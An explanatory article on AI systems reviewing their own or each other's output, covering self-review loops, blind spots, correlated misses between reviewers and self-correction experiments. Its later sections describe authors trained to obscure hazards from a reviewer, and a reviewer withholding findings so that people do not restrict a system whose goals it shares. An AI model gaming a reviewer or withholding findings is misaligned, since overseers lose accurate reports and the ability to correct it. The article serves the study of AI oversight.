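# Recursive self-review by AI systems: finding neglected safety factors, and what such loops miss

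## What recursive self-review is and why it has been proposed

In recursive self-review, an AI system repeatedly examines its own output, or that of another copy of itself, for problems that earlier passes missed. Researchers working on language models in 2022 and 2023 used the idea mainly to improve single answers. It matters for AI safety because AI systems now write more code, plans and assessments than people have time to read, and one response is to have models review them. A safety document can also be entirely accurate and still omit an important hazard, so much of the interest is in whether these loops can find omissions.

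Suppose a company wants an AI agent, a language model with tools for running commands and changing files, to maintain its servers overnight. An engineer asks a language model to draft a safety plan. The draft requires the agent to try each change on a test copy first, log every command, and wait for a staff member to approve any deletion. The engineer then asks the model what the plan omits. The model names a spending limit and a way to stop the agent mid-job, and adds both to the plan. On the second pass, it adds a rule about who reads the logs. On the third, it reports no further omissions, and the loop stops.

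Each pass here is a *self-review*, in which a model examines output from itself or from another instance of the same model. The process is recursive because the results of one review go back for another, which can happen in two ways. In *repeated review*, the model checks the same plan again for further problems, as above. In *higher-order critique*, it examines a critique. For example, the engineer could give the model the list of omissions, ask whether a spending limit is really missing and whether it matters, and then ask for a critique of that answer. Repeated review can lengthen the list, while higher-order critique mostly corrects it, for example by removing a *false alarm*, a reported problem that does not exist. A model critiquing a critique can also add new items, but that isn't what it was asked to do.

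Suppose the draft plan contains the sentence "the logging tool records every command", but the tool records only the commands from one terminal. This is an *error of commission*, a wrong statement in the work, and a reviewer can check the sentence against the manual. Now suppose the agent runs at night, the person who approves deletions works days, and the plan doesn't mention the mismatch. This is an *error of omission*, the absence of a relevant factor. To find it, a reviewer has to draw on general knowledge of what such plans need or on knowledge of this particular company.

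Omissions are also hard to count. If the plan lacks ten things that matter and the loop finds six, its *recall*, the share of existing problems that it finds, is 60%. Outside an experiment, nobody has the full list of omissions. If the four it missed all belong to a class of problem that this reviewer fails to detect on every pass, they form a *blind spot*, and more passes will not find them.

### How a model reviews text

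A language model is a very large mathematical function. Training adjusts its *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to its input text, called the *context*. The model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, appends it to the context, and repeats. The pick usually involves some chance, which is one reason a second pass over the same plan can find something new.

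Reviewing is the same operation with a different request in the context. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, wrote their review loop down in a form that makes this easy to see. M is the model, x the task, y a draft, f the feedback on it, each p a prompt, and the double bar means that one text follows another:

```
first draft:  y₀   = M(p_gen ‖ x)
feedback:     fₜ   = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ yₜ)
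revision:     yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ f₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fₜ)
```

The same M appears in all three lines, so the feedback step has no more access to the world, or to a standard of correctness, than the drafting step had. It does have a finished draft and an instruction to find fault with it, which can help a good deal. But if the weights make the model very unlikely to raise a consideration when writing a plan, they may well make it unlikely to do so when criticising one.

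How much the reviewer has in common with the author depends on the arrangement:

| Kind of review | Reviewer | What it shares with the author |
|---|---|---|
| Same-session review | The same model, in the conversation that produced the work | Weights, training data and all the earlier reasoning |
| Fresh-session review | A new instance of the same model, without that conversation | Weights and training data |
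| Cross-model review | A different model, usually from another developer | Often a good part of the training data |

A reviewer that shares the author's context reads the draft with the author's assumptions already in view. If the author assumed during drafting that staff are available to approve things, a reviewer in the same session starts from that assumption. A new session removes that influence but uses the same weights. A different model has different weights, but it may have learned from much the same text, and a hazard that few people have written about will be poorly represented in both models. The result in each case is *correlated misses*, meaning that the two reviewers miss the same problems more often than they would by chance. *Independent checking* is review by people or systems that do not share the author's model, context, information or interests, and it is a matter of degree.

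### The proposals

In the best known of the early proposals, *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI developer Anthropic used self-review to train a harmless assistant without having people label harmful answers. They gave a helpful but unguarded model prompts that people or another model had written to draw out harmful replies. Using prewritten instructions, they then had the model identify what was harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply and rewrite it. They based these instructions on 16 principles, drew one at random for each round, and ran four rounds on each of about 183,000 prompts. Then they trained a model on the revised replies. Later, a model compared pairs of replies against the principles, and those comparisons replaced human judgements of harm in the rest of the training.

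The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content, and the benefit of later revisions was less clear on inspection. Scores from a separate model trained on human preferences kept rising through all four revisions, but Bai and colleagues warn that such scores become less reliable at the high end. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked about as well, so a useful revision evidently did not depend on an accurate critique. The reviewer's task was also fairly easy in one respect, because the harmful content, such as dangerous advice or a racist remark, was nearly always in the text, and the principle specified what to look for.

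Madaan and colleagues ran their loop when the models were in use, without any training, for up to four rounds with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. These models are several generations old and their scores are out of date, but two of the seven tasks remain instructive. One required a sentence containing 20 to 30 given concepts. GPT-4's coverage score rose from 15% to 45%, and the average across the three models rose from 29.0 on the first draft to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 on the next three. The other task was school mathematics, where scores barely changed, with GPT-4 going from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of instances, although it got about a quarter of the problems wrong on the first try. If both figures cover the same problems, at least three quarters of its wrong answers passed its own review. Gains rose above five points when an outside source identified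 the wrong answers.

Such loops may find omissions less reliably in safety plans than in the concept task. The prompt for that task listed every concept that had to be present, so a missing one could be found by comparing the sentence with the list. The reviewer of a safety plan can't be given a complete list of hazards, because the reviewer's job is to produce it.

In mid-2023, the alignment researcher Seth Herd proposed reviewing an AI agent's plans just before it acts. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.) Programs such as AutoGPT, which prompts a language model in a loop to pursue a goal, had recently become popular. *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* (Herd, 2023) proposes that the agent pass each plan to a new instance of the model, which a script would prompt to describe how the plan could fail to achieve its goals and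 what its worst possible side effect is. Further instances would estimate how likely each bad outcome was, and ordinary code would average the estimates. The agent would then revise the plan or, if the danger exceeded a threshold, ask a person. This review stops or alters a particular action, whereas the critique in Constitutional AI changes the model's later training.

Herd's questions come closer to asking what is missing than anything in the two earlier loops. The argument for using a new instance is that it resembles a newcomer who reviews a committee's plan without having sat through the meetings. Herd also expected developers to adopt the check willingly, because they would want much the same review to find out whether a plan will work. He acknowledged that models had "dramatic blind spots", that a plan's flattering description of its own safety could sway the reviewer, and that developers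 would feel pressure to weaken a reviewer that vetoed too much. He did not think internal review alone could make an agent trustworthy enough to run unsupervised. Ishizaki and Sugiyama, in *Self-Adversarial Surveillance for Superalignment*, describe a similar gate, in which a copy of the model scores each output for danger before any code in it runs.

All of these are forms of first-order review, with or without repetition. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) argued for reviewing the critiques themselves. They reasoned that because checking an answer is often easier than producing one, checking a critique should be easier than writing it, and checking that check should be easier still. In their example, reviewing a long mathematical proof from scratch is hard, but judging somebody's review of it is more manageable because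 the reviewer has already identified the key steps. They compare this to a manager who evaluates subordinates' assessments and leaves the details to them.

In their protocol, a first-order critic sees the question and two candidate answers, then gives its own reasoning and verdict. A second-order critic sees all of that plus two first-order critiques, and so on. A person who could not judge the original work might still be able to judge the dispute at the top. Their own tests supported this idea better when the critics were people than when they were models. The method is weak at catching omissions because, as in the proof example, it depends on somebody lower down having identified the right step. If no critic of the server plan mentions night shifts, the person at the top sees an argument about spending limits that leaves night shifts out.

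### The argument from scale

Proponents first point to the limited time people have to read code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that started with three engineers and merged roughly 1,500 code changes in five months without typing any of the code themselves. Human attention was scarce, so the team's coding agent, Codex, reviews its own changes, requests reviews from other agents and revises until they all approve. People may review the changes but do not have to.

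*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) contains similar testimony. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. Another, who posts under the name roon, wrote that there is "really no choice" but to have a second copy of Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, read what the first one produced. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the sheer volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight while an expert with enough time could still understand each piece. Theorists had expected oversight to fail much later, when the output became too difficult for people to understand. Unlike advocates of automated review, Bodkin and colleagues conclude that staff should have to explain their work to independent auditors without AI help, and that development of that work should stop when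 they cannot.

While leading OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2023, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever forecast that people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, as Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* recounts. Bai and colleagues had already proposed AI supervision as a possible answer, provided that the supervisor's capability grows in step with that of the system it supervises and that the supervisor stays aligned. A model that reviews itself meets the capability condition more or less automatically, but the review is partly meant to determine whether the model meets the alignment condition.

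Another reason is the shortage of human researchers. According to Transformer, about a hundred people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model. By 2025 there were about six times as many, still a small fraction of the people in AI research. Copies of a model are cheap by comparison. Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, thinks the field can postpone aligning superhuman systems and start with the "much easier" task of building a model that does alignment research as well as people do and that they trust to do it more than they trust themselves. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, is much less hopeful, but he told Transformer that if progress speeds up "you don't have better options".

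There is some evidence that the labour is useful. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, from August 2026, describes an experiment in which research agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods against known failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods outperformed one-shot ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. Comparing the agents' best methods with single attempts by people somewhat favours the agents. The experimenters also named each failure and fixed the tests for success in advance, so the results do not show that the agents would have identified the right failures themselves.

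### When the loop finds nothing more

The server loop stopped because the model returned an empty list. Madaan and colleagues' algorithm stops either on a similar signal in the model's own feedback or after a fixed number of rounds. Neither condition depends on whether the work is complete. A loop can therefore indicate that the work is complete when an outsider would notice at once that something is missing.

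Sometimes the reviewer lacks a fact it needs. Lopopolo writes that anything Codex cannot access in its context while it runs effectively does not exist for it, including chat threads and whatever people carry in their heads. The server company's staff rota is that sort of knowledge. A night operator reading the plan would take about a minute to ask who approves deletions at three in the morning, but the model could review the plan a hundred times and have no particular reason to ask.

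In other cases the model has the information it needs to identify a problem but does not raise it. Transformer reports that users of Claude Opus 4.5 found glaring problems the model had failed to flag, and that it identified them immediately when asked about them directly, even though the users gave it no new facts. Greenblatt suggests that reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards some outputs and penalises others, is a cause, because a model that points out faults in its own work gets a lower reward and so learns not to.

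In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could produce a convincing but badly wrong overall safety assessment even if no AI system tries to deceive anyone. Much of safety research consists of judgements without a clear test, such as how far a laboratory result applies to a deployed model, and people get these wrong in systematic ways. Training on human approval then tends to remove the errors that people notice and leave the others. Because the models share weights and training data, errors in separate pieces of work are also correlated. In their example, ten papers each indicate that the next model is safe. If all ten rest on one unexamined assumption, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent results, and anyone who treats them as independent will be overconfident.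 It would be the same mistake to treat ten reviews of a plan by one model as independent evidence that the plan has no problems.

Bowkis and colleagues' argument is about where automated research is heading, and they grant that many of the errors in current AI output are relatively easy to catch. They are more worried about what happens when an error is missed. In most fields, later work eventually exposes a mistaken judgement. But developers act on a safety assessment by deploying the model, so it may already be in use by the time anyone discovers what the assessment left out.

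## What repeated review can and cannot find, in theory

The case for AI review usually starts from the principle that checking work is easier than producing it. A sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Wen and colleagues note that training on human feedback already relies on this principle, because people can often recognise a good answer they could not have written. Whether it helps with omissions depends on what the reviewer has to check.

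Checking a plan for an omission is easier than producing the plan if somebody has already named the omission, and roughly as hard if nobody has. For example, a reviewer can check the claim that the server plan has no rule for approving deletions at night by looking through the plan for such a rule. The claim that the plan leaves out nothing important covers every hazard the company could face, and nobody has a list of those. One counterexample would refute that claim, but to confirm it a reviewer would have to think up the hazards and compare each with the plan, which repeats the author's work.

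Wen and colleagues' best evidence for the principle comes from 32 graduates who answered exam questions and judged one another's answers. In mathematics, people answering alone got 66.3% right, people who compared two such answers in a critique got 82.5%, and people who compared two of those critiques got 90.6%. Extra labour explains only part of the rise, since a majority vote on plain answers reached 81.8% with the same total effort. Every question was multiple choice, so the right answer was always among the options and no critic had to think of one that the exam had left out.

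The limit is stricter when higher-order critics only judge points already raised. However many levels there are, the final list is a subset of what the first critics reported, so recall can only stay the same or fall. The night shift that no critic mentioned, for example, would still be missing. A critic that adds a new point is doing an ordinary first-order review with more text to read, so the arithmetic of repeated review applies to it.

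### How quickly the misses shrink

Suppose the plan omits 100 important hazards, and one pass finds 60 of them. If each pass has an independent 40% chance of missing any given hazard, five passes together miss 0.4⁵ of them, or about 1%.

Now suppose that 20 of the 100 are invisible to the model, meaning that no pass ever raises them, and that each pass misses 25% of the other 80. One pass again misses 40 hazards: the 20 invisible ones and a quarter of the 80. With b for the invisible share and q for the miss rate on the rest, the general formula is:

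```
share missed after n passes = b + (1 − b) × qⁿ
```

As n grows, the second term vanishes and b remains.

| Pass | New finds, no blind spot | Still missing, no blind spot | New finds, 20 invisible | Still missing, 20 invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 24 | 16 | 15 | 25 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 21.3 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 20.3 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 20.1 |

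The first row is the same in both cases, so someone who has run one pass can't tell whether four more will bring the total found close to all the hazards or leave a fifth of them undetected.

Real blind spots are less absolute than this. A hazard that the model raises on 2% of passes can be found, but a loop of five passes has only about a 10% chance of finding it. Fifty passes have about a 64% chance.

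Software security is a fairly close real-world parallel, because later disclosures reveal some of what a scan missed. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) describe an IBM Research system that turns past security fixes into rules, uses them to find suspicious places in a program, and has a language model judge each one. They ran it ten times on an old version of Pillow, an image-handling library, with the same small model and the same 8,115 places each time. Individual runs reported between 125 and 147 suspected flaws, and the ten together reported 243. The second run added about 32 to the first, the third added about 18, and later runs added fewer still. Repetition clearly produced more suspected flaws, but nobody had confirmed them by running the code.

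That version of Pillow also contained 21 flaws that became public later. Only five were in places that the model judged. A typical run caught one of those five, and the ten runs together caught four. The other 16 never reached the model, in eight cases because the system had no rule for that type of weakness. Any number of identical runs would therefore have missed at least 16 of the 21. This gap was in the software around the model rather than in its weights, but more runs could not have fixed it in either place.

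The experiment also casts some doubt on treating each find as an independent draw. The model judged the places in small batches, and when its verdicts changed between runs, they tended to change for a whole batch. All 509 places on which the runs flatly disagreed came from 153 of the 1,345 batches. Similarly, a reviewer that lists thirty hazards in one answer probably hasn't decided on each one independently.

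### Estimating what remains

The overlap between two passes looks like a way to measure what both missed. Biologists use overlap to count animals they can't see. They catch and mark some, release them, make a second catch, and count how many in it already carry a mark. If the marked share of the second catch matches the marked share of the population, then:

```
estimated total = (first catch × second catch) / number caught both times
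```

A large overlap between catches implies a small population. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, report that capture-recapture was first applied to software inspection in 1992. In this use, several people read the same document for faults. Each reader corresponds to a trapping day, and each fault to an animal.

If 20 of 100 hazards are invisible and each pass finds 60 of the 80 visible ones, with 45 found by both, the formula estimates a total of 60 × 60 / 45 = 80 hazards. The two passes have found 75 different hazards, so only five seem to remain, although the actual number is 25.

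The estimate of 80 is exactly right for the hazards that this model can find. A plan with 80 omissions, all visible to the model, would have produced the same three numbers. Even a tenth pass would not distinguish the two plans, because an invisible hazard never contributes to any count. Wu and colleagues applied a more elaborate estimator of the same family to their ten runs and got about 302 reportable places, which they describe as the number within reach of their rules, not the number of flaws in Pillow.

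The formula fails here because it assumes that every animal, or every fault, is equally easy to catch. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested how much this matters in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, using documents with 15 to 29 known faults that NASA software professionals had inspected. The estimates tended to be too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no method was accurate enough to rely on, and with three, the best method typically fell 27% short of the true number. With four or more, the methods that did better were those that allow some faults to be harder to find than others, and Briand and colleagues recommend one of these. Such methods can correct for faults that inspectors rarely find, but not for faults they never find.

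Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that capture-recapture produced underestimates, and proposed correcting them with a factor based on experience. The correction improved the estimates, but it requires someone to have found out by other means how much earlier inspections missed.

Another remedy is to plant known faults and see how many the reviewer finds. Briand and colleagues trace the method to 1972 and cite the standard complaint that planted faults are easier to find than natural ones. This problem is worse when a model plants the faults, because a copy of the reviewer will plant only hazards it can think of, so the test will contain only the visible kind. In the example above, the reviewer would score 75% on such a test after one pass and 99.9% after five, while a fifth of the real hazards went unnoticed.

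Tests built from real discoveries are better, though they have a milder version of the same problem. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) uses flaws found through one organisation's bug bounties, hired attackers and staff engineers, and acknowledges that each source finds some classes of flaw more than others. The test is therefore unlikely to include the kinds of flaw that all three tend to miss.

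### Why "stop when nothing new appears" fails

Many loops use a simpler estimate of completeness and stop when a pass finds nothing new. In the table above, a reviewer with 20 invisible hazards finds an average of 0.2 new ones on its fifth pass. If hazards are found independently of one another, that pass has about a 79% chance of finding nothing new. Without a blind spot, the chance is only about 21%, although by then the loop has found 99 of the 100 hazards. The loop that misses 20 hazards is therefore more likely to appear finished, because it has fewer hazards it can find and runs out of them sooner.

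An empty or short list can also mean that the model stopped looking early. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested models on programs with different numbers of security flaws. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, found 91% of the flaws in C files that contained one and 39% in files that contained nine. Repetition can help here, since each pass may find a few more flaws, provided that a short first list is not treated as evidence that little is wrong.

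### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer with different blind spots lowers the floor, because only hazards invisible to both reviewers stay permanently out of reach. Suppose each reviewer is blind to 20 of the 100 hazards and misses a quarter of those it can see. How much the second one helps depends on how far the two sets of 20 coincide:

| Hazards invisible to both | Missed after one pass from each | Number that capture-recapture would estimate as missed |
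|---|---|---|
| 20 (identical blind spots) | 25 | 5 |
| 10 (half in common) | 19 | 11 |
| 4 (only as many as chance would give) | 16 | 16 |

If the two reviewers share half their blind spots, together they miss 19 hazards after one pass each, while the first reviewer alone would miss at least 20 after any number of passes. The estimate of how many hazards remain assumes that the two reviewers' misses are independent. It improves as the overlap falls and becomes correct only when that assumption is true.

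Engineers once hoped to get this independence by keeping people apart. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of the idea. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Every program passed 200 acceptance tests before Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random cases.

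Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and as many as eight failed at once. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such cases. Using students from two universities did not prevent this, since all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed at that stage involved programs from both.

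One of these faults was an omission. The program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at the second point listed is either 180 degrees or zero. Students who had never spoken to each other left out the same one of these two cases. The specification did not cause the omission, and Knight and Leveson could not see how to prevent a fault that came from an incomplete list of cases.

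Proponents of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis, objected that better development methods would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a NASA group, which included one of the critics, had since analysed 20 programs written by a method close to the one the critics favoured. That group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson also cited a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind the shared failures. They suggested that test designers are prone to the same mistakes as programmers. The same could easily be true of reviewers and authors.

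*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Models from several developers wrote 48 programs in three programming languages, yet the programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if their errors were independent. Many had made the same geometrical mistake. Even so, taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures per million cases from 387 to 131. Correlated errors therefore reduce the benefit of a second or third opinion but do not necessarily remove it.

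Wu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion for reviewers. They ran five set-ups, including systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Visa, on an old version of the encryption library wolfSSL in which 64 flaws later became public. The best set-up found 33, and pooling all five raised the total to 43. None found the other 21, four of which were in files that none of the systems could read.

How often different language models miss the same problems has to be measured, which is infeasible for very rare failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish that failures are independent at the rates life-critical software has to meet, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. A developer who multiplies two reviewers' small miss rates to get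 a tiny combined rate is assuming independence.

### False alarms accumulate

Ron and colleagues could take a vote because all the programs answered the same question, so two correct programs outvote a wrong one. Voting works badly for omissions, because if only one of three reviewers notices the night shift, the vote goes two to one against mentioning it. A combined review looking for omissions has to keep everything that any reviewer raises, including false alarms.

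The same thing happens when a single reviewer makes repeated passes. Suppose each pass in the example with 20 invisible hazards also reports ten problems that don't exist, different ones each time. After five passes, the list contains about 80 real hazards and 50 false ones. That ratio may be acceptable, but the fifth pass alone added only 0.2 real hazards, along with ten false alarms that someone has to read.

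*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a test by a company that sells security software, measured how repeatable such reports are by having language models scan the same JavaScript code five times. Of the known flaws that the models found, 85% turned up in all five scans. Of their additional reports, only 14% turned up in all five, and half turned up in just one. On average, a single scan produced about 71 additional reports and five scans produced about 161 different ones, while the number of known flaws found barely grew. The known flaws were those that Snyk's own product had flagged, so some of the additional reports could be real flaws that the product missed.

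A second review can also fail to find anything new. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) describes an earlier experiment of his in which a second round of review raised false alarms by 62% and did not improve recall. Neither that experiment nor its write-up has been peer-reviewed.

Keeping only the reports that recur removes many false alarms, but it also discards real hazards that the model notices on only one pass in ten, which are the hazards that repetition was supposed to add. Higher-order critique is better suited to separating real hazards from false alarms, because each report is now a stated claim, which is easy for the reviewer to check.

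### Training against the reviewer

The discussion so far has assumed that the author does not adapt to the reviewer. That assumption no longer holds if a developer trains the author on the reviewer's verdicts, rewarding work in which the reviewer finds fewer faults. Constitutional AI was an early version of this, in which a model's comparisons of replies supplied part of the training signal.

The training will fix problems that the reviewer can see. Suppose it removes 90% of the 80 visible hazards and leaves the 20 invisible ones, since nothing in the reward depends on them. The plan is much better, because it now omits 28 hazards instead of 100, but one pass of review finds only six of the 28. Recall has dropped from 60% to 21% even though the reviewer hasn't changed, because most of the hazards it could find are gone.

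An author can also lower the number of reported problems without fixing a hazard, by writing the plan so that the reviewer misses it, for instance with a confident paragraph on approvals that never mentions who is awake. This earns the same reward as a fix. If half of the 72 hazards the reviewer no longer detects were fixed and the other half merely obscured, 64 remain in the plan instead of 28, and the reviewer still finds six. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever lowers the count.

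When author and reviewer are the same model, the training can also shift what the reviewer objects to. A developer can reduce these problems by keeping a separate reviewer whose verdicts never enter training, and by checking whether it also finds fewer faults when the training reviewer does. The separate reviewer has blind spots too, but training has not pushed the work towards them. This protection gradually weakens if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the separate reviewer is also satisfied.

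A reviewer may also have a reason to withhold something it has found. Training may have penalised it for raising problems, or the finding may lead people to restrict a system whose goals the reviewer shares. In the miss-rate formula, such a finding counts as an invisible hazard because its chance of being reported stays near zero on every pass. New copies of the model probably have the same reason to withhold it. Planted faults may give false reassurance, since a reviewer could report those and still withhold others. A reviewer without that reason helps, as does evidence that doesn't depend on any reviewer's account.

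### What can shrink a blind spot

The arithmetic treats the 20 invisible hazards as fixed, but whether a model can find a hazard depends on its prompt, tools and information, all of which a developer can change. If a change lets the model find half of the 20, the floor falls to 10, as it does when a second reviewer shares half of the first's blind spots.

The easiest change is to vary the prompt. A model asked "What does this plan omit?" may never mention the night shift, but it very likely will if asked to "go through the plan hour by hour and say who does each step." Users of Claude Opus 4.5 relied on the same effect when they got it to identify problems simply by asking about them. A model can also write its own varied prompts, and some will uncover things that earlier prompts missed. But its questions come from the same weights as its answers, so a person who has worked a night shift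 may still think of a better question.

Giving a reviewer outside knowledge can help more than using a stronger model. Wu and colleagues got their best result on wolfSSL from a small, cheap model guided by rules from past security fixes. It found 33 of the 64 flaws, while OpenAI's system, running the much more expensive GPT-5.5, found 22. However, the people who built the winning system ran the test, it covered only one library, and their system also reported about twice as many suspected flaws. The Pillow experiment suggests something similar. Ten runs of the small model covered at least 97% of what three other OpenAI models reported when they judged the same places. Most of the known flaws that the scan missed were never on the list of places to judge, so a better judge could not have found them.

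Rules from the past also have limits. One of the wolfSSL flaws that no system found was the reuse of a number that must be new for each record the software encrypts. The mistake only exists across several records, and Wu and colleagues' rules describe dangerous operations at a single place in the code, so none of them could express it. Tools that run the software and monitor its behavior might catch such a flaw if someone has specified which numbers must not repeat.

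The information missing from the server plan is much more ordinary. The model could learn about the night shift if it were given the staff rota, or allowed to send a test request for approval at three in the morning and wait for a reply.

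## Experiments in which a model checks its own work

Early experiments on self-review mostly used questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, so that researchers could count how often a review helped and how often it did harm. The best-known negative result comes from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had a model answer a question, review its own answer, and answer again with the review in view, for up to two rounds. Earlier studies had reported large gains from this procedure, but in those studies the loop stopped as soon as the answer matched the answer key. Huang and colleagues ran it with and without the key:

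| Model and questions | No review | One review | Two reviews | Reviews that stop at the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The answer key accounts for the whole gain, because a loop that stops at the right answer can never replace it with a wrong one. Without the key, GPT-3.5 kept about three quarters of its mathematics answers, and its changes introduced more errors than they corrected. The common-sense questions were multiple choice, and their wrong options tend to look relevant, so asking the model to look for problems was often enough to make it abandon the right option. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4-Turbo, and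 none produced a gain.

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" also questioned gains that other researchers had credited to critique. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers over two rounds, accuracy in school mathematics rose from 76.7% to 83.0%. A majority vote among nine separate answers, which uses the same number of responses, reached 88.2%.

Huang and colleagues also retested a task from Madaan and colleagues in which a model must include a given list of concepts in its text. This test is more directly relevant to omissions. With the original prompts, review raised the coverage score from 53.0% to 61.1%. Huang and colleagues then moved the more informative instructions from the review prompt into the drafting prompt. The first draft now scored 81.8%, and reviewing it lowered the score to 75.1%. Review had mostly helped by adding a requirement that the original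 drafting prompt left out.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the literature up to May 2024 and found similar flaws in much of it. Some studies relied on answer keys that no real user would have. Others started from weak first drafts, or allowed web search only in the correction step when the drafting step could have used it too. Excluding these studies, Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that prompting alone makes models correct themselves in general tasks. They attributed this to the models' poor feedback on their own drafts rather than to the rewriting.

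Self-correction worked when the model had reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running its code, or had been fine-tuned (trained further) on a lot of data. It also worked with prompting alone in a few tasks where the answer splits into parts that the model can check separately, such as a list of names. Checking each name can remove the wrong ones, but there is no corresponding check for missing names.

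The models in these studies are now several generations old, but more capable models are not automatically better at correcting themselves. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats detecting an error, locating it and correcting it as separate abilities. In its tests, weaker models such as GPT-3.5 corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model, possibly because stronger models no longer make the shallow errors and those that remain are harder to fix. If so, the correction rate depends as much on the difficulty of the errors as on the reviewer's ability.

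### The same error in two places

One way around this is to give every model the same errors, as Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, did. A chat model receives the whole conversation as one text, with markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Tsui, an independent researcher, took a question and a wrong answer, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, and put the wrong answer in one of two places. In one version it opened the model's own turn, as if the model had just written it, and the model continued from there. In the other it was part of the user's message, and the model replied to it. The question and the error were identical. Tsui then compared how often the model still reached the right final answer:

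```
blind-spot rate = 1 − (share right, error in the model's own turn)
                      ÷ (share right, error in the user's message)
```

Tsui's blind spot rate is 65% for a model that corrects 80% of the errors in a user's message and 28% of the same errors in its own turn. A rate of zero means that the model corrects errors equally often in both places. Tsui's measure covers errors that the model demonstrably can correct, unlike the blind spot in the miss-rate formula.

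Across 14 open models with no special training in reasoning, the rate averaged 64.5%. The effect appeared in sets of 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted errors, and 448 solutions containing errors a language model had made. The rate was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outsiders can't write the opening of the model's turn in most commercial models, so the test is hard to repeat on the strongest current systems.

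Tsui calls the ability to correct these errors latent, meaning that the model has it but doesn't use it. Tsui's main argument is that a model that corrects an error in a user's message evidently has the knowledge the correction requires. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn, the blind-spot rate fell by 89.3% on average, although the word contains no information about the problem. In Qwen3-14B, for example, the share of right answers rose from 12% to 87%. Tsui also altered the internal activity of two small models, shifting it towards the pattern that appears when the error comes from a user. The models then corrected more of the errors in their own turns, even though the text had not changed.

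Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, show little or none of the effect. Qwen3-14B can run with or without reasoning. With reasoning on, it got 84% right, about the same as with "Wait". The difference probably comes from training data. Words such as "Wait" and "However" often introduce a change of mind. The typical example in five common collections of training conversations contains none of these correction markers, while in two large collections written by reasoning models it contains 30 and 170. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these collections cut its blind-spot rate by 76%.

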